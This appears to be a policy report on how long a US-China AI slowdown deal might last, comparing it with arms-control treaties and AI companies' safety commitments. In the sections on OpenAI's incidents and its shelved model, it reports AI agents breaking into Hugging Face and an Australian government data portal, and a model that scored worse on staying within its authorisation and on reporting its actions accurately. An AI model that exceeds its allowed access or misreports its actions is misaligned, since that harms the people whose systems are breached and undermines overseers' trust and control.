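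Even when both governments see the problem, it is hard to respond to. In Coe and Vaynman's model, as in Fearon's, the threat of ending cooperation deters cheating. That threat doesn't help when algorithms improve or a third country builds data centres, because nobody has cheated. When a government does cheat, the breach may be too small to justify ending the deal. Russia stopped taking part in the transparency arrangements of New START, its last nuclear treaty with the United States, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. The United States could have responded by abandoning the limits on warheads as well, but those limits were the part of the treaty it most wanted to keep.

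The remaining option is to tighten the limit. This normally needs the consent of both governments, whereas either can leave the deal on its own. If the deal keeps the existing limit in force until both sides agree to change it, a government that gains from a weak limit can preserve it by prolonging the negotiations.

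## How long arms-control agreements have lasted

No government has signed a slowdown deal, so the best evidence about how long one might last comes from arms control. Most well-known limits between rival powers stayed in force for 10 to 31 years, and several had stopped working properly long before they ended. There are few cases to learn from. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms-control agreements since 1713, making them only slightly more common than wars between states. Many of these are peace settlements or demilitarised zones, which have little in common with a limit on AI.

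### Warships between the world wars

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships that none of them could comfortably afford. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to stop building new ones for ten years, with a few exceptions. They also fixed the total tonnage of the American, British and Japanese battle fleets at a ratio of 5:5:3. Lippert (2024) notes in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* that no joint body monitored compliance. Governments did this themselves through naval attachés and intelligence, which was easier because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide.

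The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of each cruiser but not the number of cruisers, so the navies competed by building more of them. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 closed most of this gap, though France and Italy did not accept its new limits. Many Japanese officers resented that Japan was allowed a smaller fleet than the United States or Britain. A nationalist shot the Japanese prime minister who had pushed the London treaty through, and opponents of the limits gained influence over the next few years. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and the limits ended two years later. Before they ended, Japan was already designing the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, when the treaty allowed 35,000. The United States, Britain and France signed a replacement treaty in 1936 but loosened it in 1938, three years before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor.

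### Nuclear limits between Washington and Moscow

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles, because if one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more to get through. The treaty allowed each side two defensive sites with 100 interceptor missiles each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Each side checked compliance mostly by satellite, and a joint commission dealt with complaints. *The Purposes of Arms Control* uses the treaty as its main example of a limit that served several purposes at once.

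In 1983, American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one. Moscow insisted for six years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the breach and dismantled the radar. The treaty survived until American policy changed. George W. Bush wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, and in December 2001 he gave six months' notice of withdrawal. The treaty let a party leave if extraordinary events had "jeopardized its supreme interests", and each party could judge this for itself. Russia responded by abandoning START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The two countries still agreed on other cuts in 2002, so there was no immediate arms race, but Vladimir Putin later presented a series of new Russian weapons as an answer to American defences.

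The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Inspectors watched the destruction, visited bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside a missile factory in each country. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from the outside, by measuring the neutrons coming from their warheads.

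Vaynman argues that adversaries are more likely to reach arms-control agreements when politics in one of the countries is unsettled. A government that was sure its rival would cheat becomes less sure and is willing to risk an agreement, but only with strict inspections. In late 1986, Soviet advisers were trying to work out what Ronald Reagan's falling popularity and his party's election losses meant for American policy, while the Americans were arguing about whether the new Soviet leaders really intended to cooperate. If Vaynman is right, such agreements may not last long, because the politics that made them possible will probably keep changing after the signing.

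The INF Treaty's inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to the American government, Russia began testing a banned cruise missile in 2008. The United States made the accusation public in 2014, and Russia denied it. China, which was never a party, had meanwhile built many missiles of the kind the treaty banned. The United States withdrew in August 2019 and tested a missile of this kind within three weeks.

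The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* traces a separate series of treaties limiting long-range weapons back to the early 1970s. START, in force from 1994 to 2009, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under the treaty's own counting rules. New START followed in 2011 with a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, up to 18 inspections a year and regular exchanges of data. In 2021 the parties extended it for five years, the only extension the treaty allowed.

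Inspections under New START stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but said it would respect the treaty's numerical limits, and the United States then withheld its own data. For the treaty's last three years, each side could check the other's compliance with those limits only through its own satellites and other intelligence.

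New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia had offered to keep the treaty's main limits, but the United States wanted a better agreement that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal that neither side would do anything drastic for six months while the two countries talked. The talks had not begun by late September, when a Kremlin spokesman said they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). In November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but announced no timetable and no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

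### The Iran nuclear agreement

In 2015, Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for 15 years (weapons need about 90%) and to keep only a small stock. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitored the main sites with cameras and frequent inspections, and repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. American officials estimated that the deal increased the time Iran would need to make enough material for a bomb from two or three months to about a year.

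Trump had campaigned against the Iran nuclear agreement, and he withdrew the United States from it in May 2018. Iran kept to the limits for another year and then broke them one by one. It was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021 and removed many of the IAEA's cameras in 2022. What was left of the agreement lapsed in October 2025, a few months after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

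A wider war began with American and Israeli strikes in late February 2026. When the United States and Iran signed a preliminary deal that June, the head of the IAEA said that any Iranian promise not to build a bomb would need "very strong" verification (Al-Monitor, *UN says Iran nuclear pledge needs 'very strong' verification*, 2026). Inspectors had done their job under the 2015 agreement, but they could not make a new American president support it. By November 2026 the two countries were in a standoff, each blockading the other around the Strait of Hormuz (Croucher, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, 2026).

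### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the three official custodians of the Biological Weapons Convention, yet after signing it built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical business. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist,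 defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

The Biological Weapons Convention is the clearest case of an agreement that weakened without ending. For 17 years, it restrained the countries that obeyed it, while the Soviet Union used it as cover for a secret weapons program. No country withdrew, and the convention is still in force. It still has no inspectors because the United States rejected a draft inspection system in 2001, partly to protect its drug companies' secrets.

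The same gap between how long a treaty exists and how long it works properly appears in most of the other cases.

| Agreement | Years in force | Years before serious trouble | The trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 13 | 11 | Japan gave notice |
| ABM Treaty | 30 | 11 | The US found a forbidden radar |
| INF Treaty | 31 | 20 | Russia tested a banned missile, by the US account |
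| START | 15 | None comparable | |
| New START | 15 | 9 | Inspections stopped |
| Iran agreement | 10, on paper | 2 | The US withdrew |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 51 so far | 0 | The Soviet Union built a secret programme |

The median agreement among the seven here was in force for 15 years and ran into serious trouble after 11, so the years in force alone give too favourable a picture. What counts as serious trouble is a matter of judgement, and seven famous cases aren't a random sample.

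### Two agreements that lasted, and one never concluded

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the CFCs then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every UN member has ratified it, and countries have eliminated about 99% of the substances it controls. CFCs were a small part of the economy, and large producers such as DuPont expected to sell the substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out and provided money to help poorer members switch. The parties can tighten the schedule for chemicals already listed by a two-thirds vote, without a new treaty.

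The protocol has also recovered from a serious breach. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years, and later studies traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions soon fell. Anyone with the right instruments could measure the gas in the air, so no government could hide the evidence.

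The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has about 190 members. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to get them, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. North Korea, the only member to have left, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty has lasted partly because most members don't want nuclear weapons as long as their neighbours don't have them, and many had the protection of a superpower. Both superpowers also wanted the treaty and pressed their allies to join.

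The NPT is now under strain. In September 2026, Iran's parliament was preparing a bill to leave it, according to the Russian newspaper Izvestia (Melnikova, 2026, *Скорого выхода Ирана из ДНЯО ожидать не следует. И вот почему*). In November, Iran said it had not suspended its commitments under the treaty (Dominican Republic Post, 2026, *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb*).

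The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a weak precedent for a slowdown deal between the United States and China because its strictest limits fall on the countries with the least to give up. The five official nuclear powers kept their weapons and made only a vague promise to negotiate disarmament, whereas a slowdown deal would restrict the two countries leading in AI.

The United States proposed something more like a slowdown deal in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or managed every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and no country could have vetoed punishment for a breach. The Americans would have given up their bombs once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them to disarm first and refused to give up its veto. It tested its own bomb in 1949.

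### How often states leave treaties

Helfer's *Exiting Treaties* (2005) was the first broad count of withdrawals from treaties with more than two parties. He found 1,547 withdrawals and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or about one withdrawal for every 21 ratifications. Of the 5,416 such treaties concluded after 1945, 191 (3.5%) had lost at least one member. This share understates the risk over a treaty's whole life, since many were still young when he counted. Of the 265 concluded between 1945 and 1949, 14% had lost a member.

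Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* counts only cases in which one state leaves while the others remain bound. There were 572 such withdrawals from 1945 to 2010, compared with 74,255 ratifications, or less than 1%. In the seven years after a withdrawal, the remaining members join 7.9% fewer agreements with the state that left, while countries outside the treaty don't react in the same way. When the United States left the Iran agreement, for instance, the other parties said they were disappointed that it had failed to meet its obligations. The prime minister of Australia, which was not a party, also expressed regret but added that Trump had long promised to leave. A 7.9% drop is a real loss, but it would hardly deter a government that thought it could win the race to superintelligence.

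These low withdrawal rates are weak evidence of how long security treaties between rivals last. Most treaties deal with routine matters such as trade rules or labour standards, where a member has little to gain by leaving. Both studies also exclude two-party treaties, which Helfer says states leave much more often. The ABM Treaty, for example, had two parties and ended when one withdrew. Neither study would count the expiry of New START or the Soviet biological weapons programme as a withdrawal. A count like Helfer's would miss nearly every failure in the table above.

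Lippert's study is much closer to the case of AI. It scores 22 agreements on conventional arms in Europe since the First World War from 0 (failure) to 1 (success), and rates 13 as successes, five as partial successes and four as failures. But only five of the 22 were peacetime agreements in which rival great powers limited their national forces: the Washington, London and Anglo-German naval treaties, the INF Treaty, and the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. None of these five was a full success, and they averaged 0.28. The other 17, many of them demilitarised zones or settlements after a war, averaged 0.81.

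The scores depend heavily on how long an agreement lasted. By Lippert's guidelines, one that lasted less than ten years gets 0, and one that lasted more than 20 years before rivals abandoned it gets 0.6. The INF Treaty therefore counts as a partial success even though it removed thousands of missiles. Five cases are too few for a reliable rate, but a US-China slowdown deal would resemble this group most. Lippert also found that agreements between great powers were more likely to fail when they gave no authority to an outside body, and Plan A has no global regulator.

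Governments write treaties with changing circumstances in mind. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2016) examines a random sample of 234 agreements. About 70% let a member withdraw, and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a member set aside an obligation without leaving. Most agreements also have an end date. According to the book's first chapter, *(Re)discovering the continent*, just over half of environmental agreements and over 80% of economic ones have one. Koremenos's earlier article *Contracting around International Uncertainty* found that governments choose end dates more often when the future is uncertain and they are wary of risk.

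A treaty's expiry is not always a failure. START ended on schedule, and its successor, New START, was in place 14 months later. But an end date forces governments to renegotiate by a set date, however bad their relations are, and New START's fell during the war in Ukraine.

An agreement's legal form also seems to affect how long it lasts. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko examined 7,966 American agreements in force at some point between 1982 and 2012. Treaties approved by the Senate lasted significantly longer than executive agreements, even after controlling for other differences. Nyarko attributes this to the political difficulty of getting the Senate's consent, which shows other countries that a president is serious. The Iran agreement never went through this process. But presidents also withdrew from the ABM and INF treaties, which the Senate had approved, without asking it again.

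### How far the comparison holds

Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, write that AI differs from nuclear weapons in that private companies are developing it, it is digital rather than physical, and it changes faster than diplomats can negotiate.

AI agreements are much more likely to weaken over time because the technology changes so quickly. The negotiators of 1922 could assume that a battleship would still matter in 1935. If the compute needed for a given AI capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, it would fall by a factor of 1.6 million over the 13 years that the Washington treaty lasted. Limits on research would slow this, but no fixed threshold could remain effective through a fall close to that size. The Montreal Protocol shows that parties can keep updating a limit, though its members were not military rivals and had years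 between revisions.

AI is also much more valuable commercially than anything these treaties limited. Battleships and missiles cost governments money, so limiting them freed up money for other things. A slowdown deal would instead cost companies income, and the loss would grow every year as the systems they could have built became more valuable. The ozone agreement also restricted a profitable product, but its makers could sell substitutes. AI companies could do the same only to the extent that the models the deal allowed satisfied customers. A slowdown would be easier to sustain than a pause in this respect, because companies could keep improving the models they sell.

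Private ownership probably matters less by itself. Inspectors already visit privately owned nuclear power stations, and chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the owners of those plants mostly don't want to make weapons, whereas a slowdown deal would restrict what AI companies most want to do. On the other hand, AI companies' employees can change jobs and talk to journalists, at least in the United States. Pasechnik had to flee abroad before he could expose Biopreparat.

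The most worrying difference between nuclear and AI agreements may be how much a party could gain by cheating. Under New START, a few hundred hidden warheads would have gained either side little, because the other would still have had more than enough to retaliate, so nuclear limits could survive some cheating and uncertainty. A covert project that reached superintelligence first might leave the other side unable to respond. In this respect, AI today looks more like nuclear weapons in 1946, when the first few bombs would have changed the balance of power, than in 1972, when each side had thousands. The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree to limit their arsenals until a small advantage no longer mattered much.

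AI's dependence on hardware makes a deal easier to keep. Fujimoto and Benz say that AI advances in small laboratories and computing clusters, but Scher and colleagues point out that frontier models still need thousands of specialised chips. Inspectors would find a large data centre much more easily than they could have found a Soviet germ laboratory, at least until more efficient training makes large data centres unnecessary. But they would also have to work out what the chips were doing. INF inspectors could settle a dispute with a neutron detector, and Fujimoto and Benz stress that nobody has a comparable test for whether an AI system is dangerous.

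A danger shared by both sides should also make cheating less attractive. A Soviet missile mainly threatened other countries, but an AI system that escaped human control would also threaten the country that built it. The closest precedent is the ozone layer, since everyone who released CFCs was damaging their own protection from the sun. But by the time governments agreed to limit CFCs, scientists had measured a hole over Antarctica, while the danger of an AI takeover is still a forecast that many officials doubt. Even direct experience of a danger may not deter cheating. The Soviet leadership continued its biological weapons programme for more than a decade after anthrax from one of its own plants killed Soviet citizens.

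## What became of AI developers' promises to governments

Arms-control treaties mostly limited weapons that governments owned. Under a slowdown deal, each government would also have to control its country's AI companies, and none has yet legally limited how fast they develop AI. The closest evidence comes from the promises companies have made to governments since 2023 and the safety policies they have written for themselves, nearly all of which were voluntary.

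### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed up that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They agreed to test new models for dangerous abilities, with outside help, and to tell governments and each other about risks. They also agreed to guard model weights against theft and to publish what their models could and couldn't safely do. None of them promised to slow down, and the White House attached no penalties and created no way to check compliance.

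Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) later checked themselves whether the 16 companies had kept their commitments, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the original wording, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety, took the top six places.

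The companies scored worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. A slowdown deal would depend heavily on this security, because a covert project that stole a finished model would not need the large training run that inspectors look for. But a zero only means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence. A company may protect its weights well without disclosing how, and some of the signatories hardly develop models at all. The scores could also be too generous, since they rely on the companies' own accounts, so the study is a better guide to the companies' openness than to their behavior.

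Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, but nobody cancelled the companies' commitments. The companies had said they would follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so the commitments formally remain in effect.

### The Seoul commitments and the testing institutes

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it would not tolerate. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris the following February. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. This is the closest most of them have come to telling governments that they would stop. But each company chose its own threshold and decided for itself whether a model had crossed it, and the promise was not legally binding.

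Most of the largest developers published a framework in time, but Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft, and several smaller signatories had nothing. There was also little anyone could do about a suspected breach, because the commitments were not legally binding. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and published the first safety information about it some three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul commitments, which included being open about any government role in testing. Google replied that it was meeting them. By late 2026, the frameworks were the main part of the Seoul commitments that remained, and the companies can rewrite them whenever they like.

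Government testing began just as informally. At a British summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should help test models before release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not yet let Britain's new AI Safety Institute do so. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the equivalent American institute access to major new models before and after release. The two institutes jointly tested new models from both companies later that year.

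These agreements let officials examine a model and give advice, but not block its release. Both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. When the Trump administration wanted two Anthropic models off the market in early summer 2026, it used export controls instead. The testing agreements would still be useful to a slowdown deal because they have given officials some practice at examining unreleased models, though none at telling a company to stop.

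### How Anthropic and OpenAI rewrote their own rules

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a Preparedness Framework in December. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI rules, describes OpenAI's framework as limiting deployment or development based on a model's risk. Both companies have since changed what they say about stopping.

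| Policy | When the company would stop or delay | What a rival's conduct could change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Pause training if safety measures can't keep up | Looser rules only in an extreme emergency |
| Anthropic, 2024 | No training or release without adequate safeguards | Weaker safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Delay if clearly ahead, or if all close rivals have strong safeguards and Anthropic doesn't | No promise to delay in a close race with a careless rival |
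| OpenAI, 2023 | No further development of a model whose risk stays critical despite safeguards | No such clause |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Halt development at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Adjusted requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

The biggest change came in February 2026. Anthropic's original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this requirement with a list of measures the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do, and a list of stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

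Anthropic said it rewrote its policy because a prisoner's dilemma keeps companies racing. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Its announcement (Anthropic, 2026) presented the rewrite as a way to keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. The new policy does require regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

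In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison for the research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund write that Anthropic's old policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable and included a commitment to pause. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. He also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic can't.

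Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and its argument about rivals is sound but incomplete. The company also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It therefore gave up the promise because keeping it might later put the company at a disadvantage, before that had happened. This is relevant to any government deciding whether to rely on a voluntary pledge.

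In the new policy, Anthropic makes two promises to delay. If it is clearly ahead with a model that can greatly speed up AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors have contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which one company is careless, the case that most worries supporters of a slowdown. The company clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, according to its log of changes (Anthropic, 2026).

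OpenAI's clause about rivals, added in April 2025, has more conditions. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce that it was adjusting its requirements. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. OpenAI said it made the wider rewrite because stronger models need more planning and more frequent releases need tests that it can run more often.

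Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause about rivals and of OpenAI's decision to stop requiring tests for whether its models could spread disinformation. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI had not yet worked out what it would do about Critical capabilities. This is a serious gap, because a company that promises to halt until it has specified safeguards can resume as soon as it specifies them.

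If several companies have clauses like OpenAI's, one careless release could weaken the rules at all of them. But conditions tied to competitors' behavior could also help a slowdown deal, because Anthropic promises to match its competitors' precautions if it has strong evidence of them, and inspectors could supply that evidence.

### OpenAI's rules in practice

OpenAI's promise about Critical capabilities was tested in August 2026. On August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

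OpenAI had been tightening its security since July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August, as was much of the work on Astra. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covered. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level (*Path to Astra*, 2026). It released the model two days later with stronger protections against harmful hacking (*Safety overview*, 2026).

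OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) required the company to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. Some Astra training continued in August under the new security rules. The safeguards were ready by the time OpenAI confirmed the Critical level, which matters if the duty to halt began only then. But if the duty began with the warning on August 7, OpenAI arguably slowed down when it should have stopped. Nobody outside the company had the authority to decide which reading was right.

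In a clearer case of restraint, OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to put it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. OpenAI's safety head, Saachi Jain, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two tests (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). One tested whether the model stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other whether it reported its actions accurately.

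OpenAI gave up a finished product here though no law required it to, which is good evidence that a company's own standards can influence its decisions. It is weaker evidence about a slowdown, because a slowdown deal would limit training, and a company that cancels a release can go straight on to training its next model.

### Anthropic meets its threshold

On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. In October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. Anthropic based the new determination in the November 10 version on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner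 found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Declaring the threshold met before a model has demonstrably crossed it is cautious, because benchmarks show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. But the declaration does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Under its policy, the company plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats. It also plans more security research, alignment testing and outside review. It recommends a much higher standard for the industry as a whole, under which a developer should be able to argue convincingly that neither a hostile state nor the developer's own chief executive could use its models to cause a catastrophe.

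OpenAI's comparable rule calls for a halt once AI can fully automate AI research. One sign of this would be that, for several months, a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is lower, at twice the normal speed rather than about five times, but reaching it doesn't oblige the company to stop. A slowdown deal that adopted either company's rule would let AI development speed up considerably before imposing any limit.

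Anthropic has sometimes done more than it promised. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the October filing, that the company would not slow frontier AI development on its own. A month later, Anthropic postponed training its next model.

### What the public and other governments learned, and when

Companies have a better record of publishing bad news than one might expect. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the company's estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low. It also disclosed that filters meant to stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons had not covered some use of the model for eleven months, a gap The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had promised such filters, so this was a serious lapse, and outsiders learned of it because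 the company told them. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought the company had revealed a lot that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

The same report was less candid about how much AI was speeding up research. Its public version put the speedup at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and judged that the public report understated the speedup.

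The threshold was two, so a reader of the public version, which said "less than two" rather than "about two", would have thought Anthropic was further from the threshold than it was. Even so, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low. It found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold by then, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

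Outsiders could make this comparison only because Anthropic gave METR access, on terms the company agreed to. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an earlier review of another part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but approved it without redactions. Anthropic could still redact evidence from the study of research speed, but METR kept the right to disclose that it had done so. An inspector under a slowdown deal would need to report to a foreign government without asking the company's permission.

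OpenAI's incidents show a more basic problem, which is that developers may be slow to detect or disclose what their systems have done. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face break-in a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reported in November. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Either OpenAI knew about the breach early on and was slow to warn the government, or its monitoring missed its own agent breaking into a government system.

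Either explanation is bad for the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to open, because Washington can't warn Beijing about an incident that an American company has not reported or has not noticed.

### When a promise has a law behind it

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a partial exception among these voluntary promises. Companies choose whether to sign it, but the AI Act imposes the underlying duties on everyone who sells such models in the EU. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, and following the code is a recognised way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign but must still obey the Act.

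The code is also more specific than the earlier promises. For example, a company that learns its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach should report it to the EU within five days. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for these models with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide revenue. A few months is too short to tell whether the threat of fines changes what companies do.

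Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

Both laws also mostly concern models that companies release. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate framework, introduced in OpenAI (2026), to explain how it meets the European and Californian requirements. The framework covers models the company has deployed externally, and internal models only in some cases. A slowdown deal would have to cover models still in training.

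There is limited evidence that legal duties make companies more careful. Anthropic made its plainest admission about missed accelerations in a securities filing, where misleading investors can lead to lawsuits, although it may have had more to disclose by then. Anthropic also took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market when the government used export controls against them, something no voluntary agreement had required it to do. But it obeyed for only several weeks, which is much easier than obeying for ten years, and the order did not stop its research.

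The record of voluntary promises is better evidence about which promises are hard to keep. Companies have accepted delays of a few weeks and cancelled a product, but Anthropic no longer promises to stop in a close race with a careless rival, and OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival is careless. A law that applied to every developer would remove much of the reason for these exceptions, at least within one country. A company that wanted to loosen a limit would also have to persuade the government, as Nvidia tried to do with chip exports, with some success, instead of just publishing a new version of its policy.

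## What happens to AI development if a deal fails

When a slowdown deal ends, developers have more chips than when it began, and they know about methods that the deal had stopped them from using. In a July 2026 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson calls these "dry tinder" and argues that they could make a race after a failed Plan A much faster and more dangerous than the race the plan sets out to prevent. The deal would also leave behind safety research and other benefits, so the outcome depends heavily on whether these have grown more than the dry tinder by the time the deal fails.

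### How much faster the race would be

Plan A holds back algorithmic progress but lets compute grow, because inspectors can count chips. By the plan's figures, which Davidson cites, the world's compute would grow about fivefold a year from 2030 through 2033 and about 60% a year after that. The world would have roughly 100 times as much compute by the start of 2033 and roughly 10,000 times as much by 2040.

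By the plan's estimate, ten times the compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Compute would have grown 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, making an explosion about 25 times faster (5²). By 2040 it would have grown 10,000-fold, making an explosion about 625 times faster (5⁴). An explosion that would have taken a year with the compute of 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

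These results are very sensitive to the factor of five.

| Speed-up from ten times the compute | Speed in 2033 | A year becomes | Speed in 2040 | A year becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4× | 3 months | 16× | 23 days |
| 3 | 9× | 41 days | 81× | 4.5 days |
| 5 | 25× | 15 days | 625× | 14 hours |

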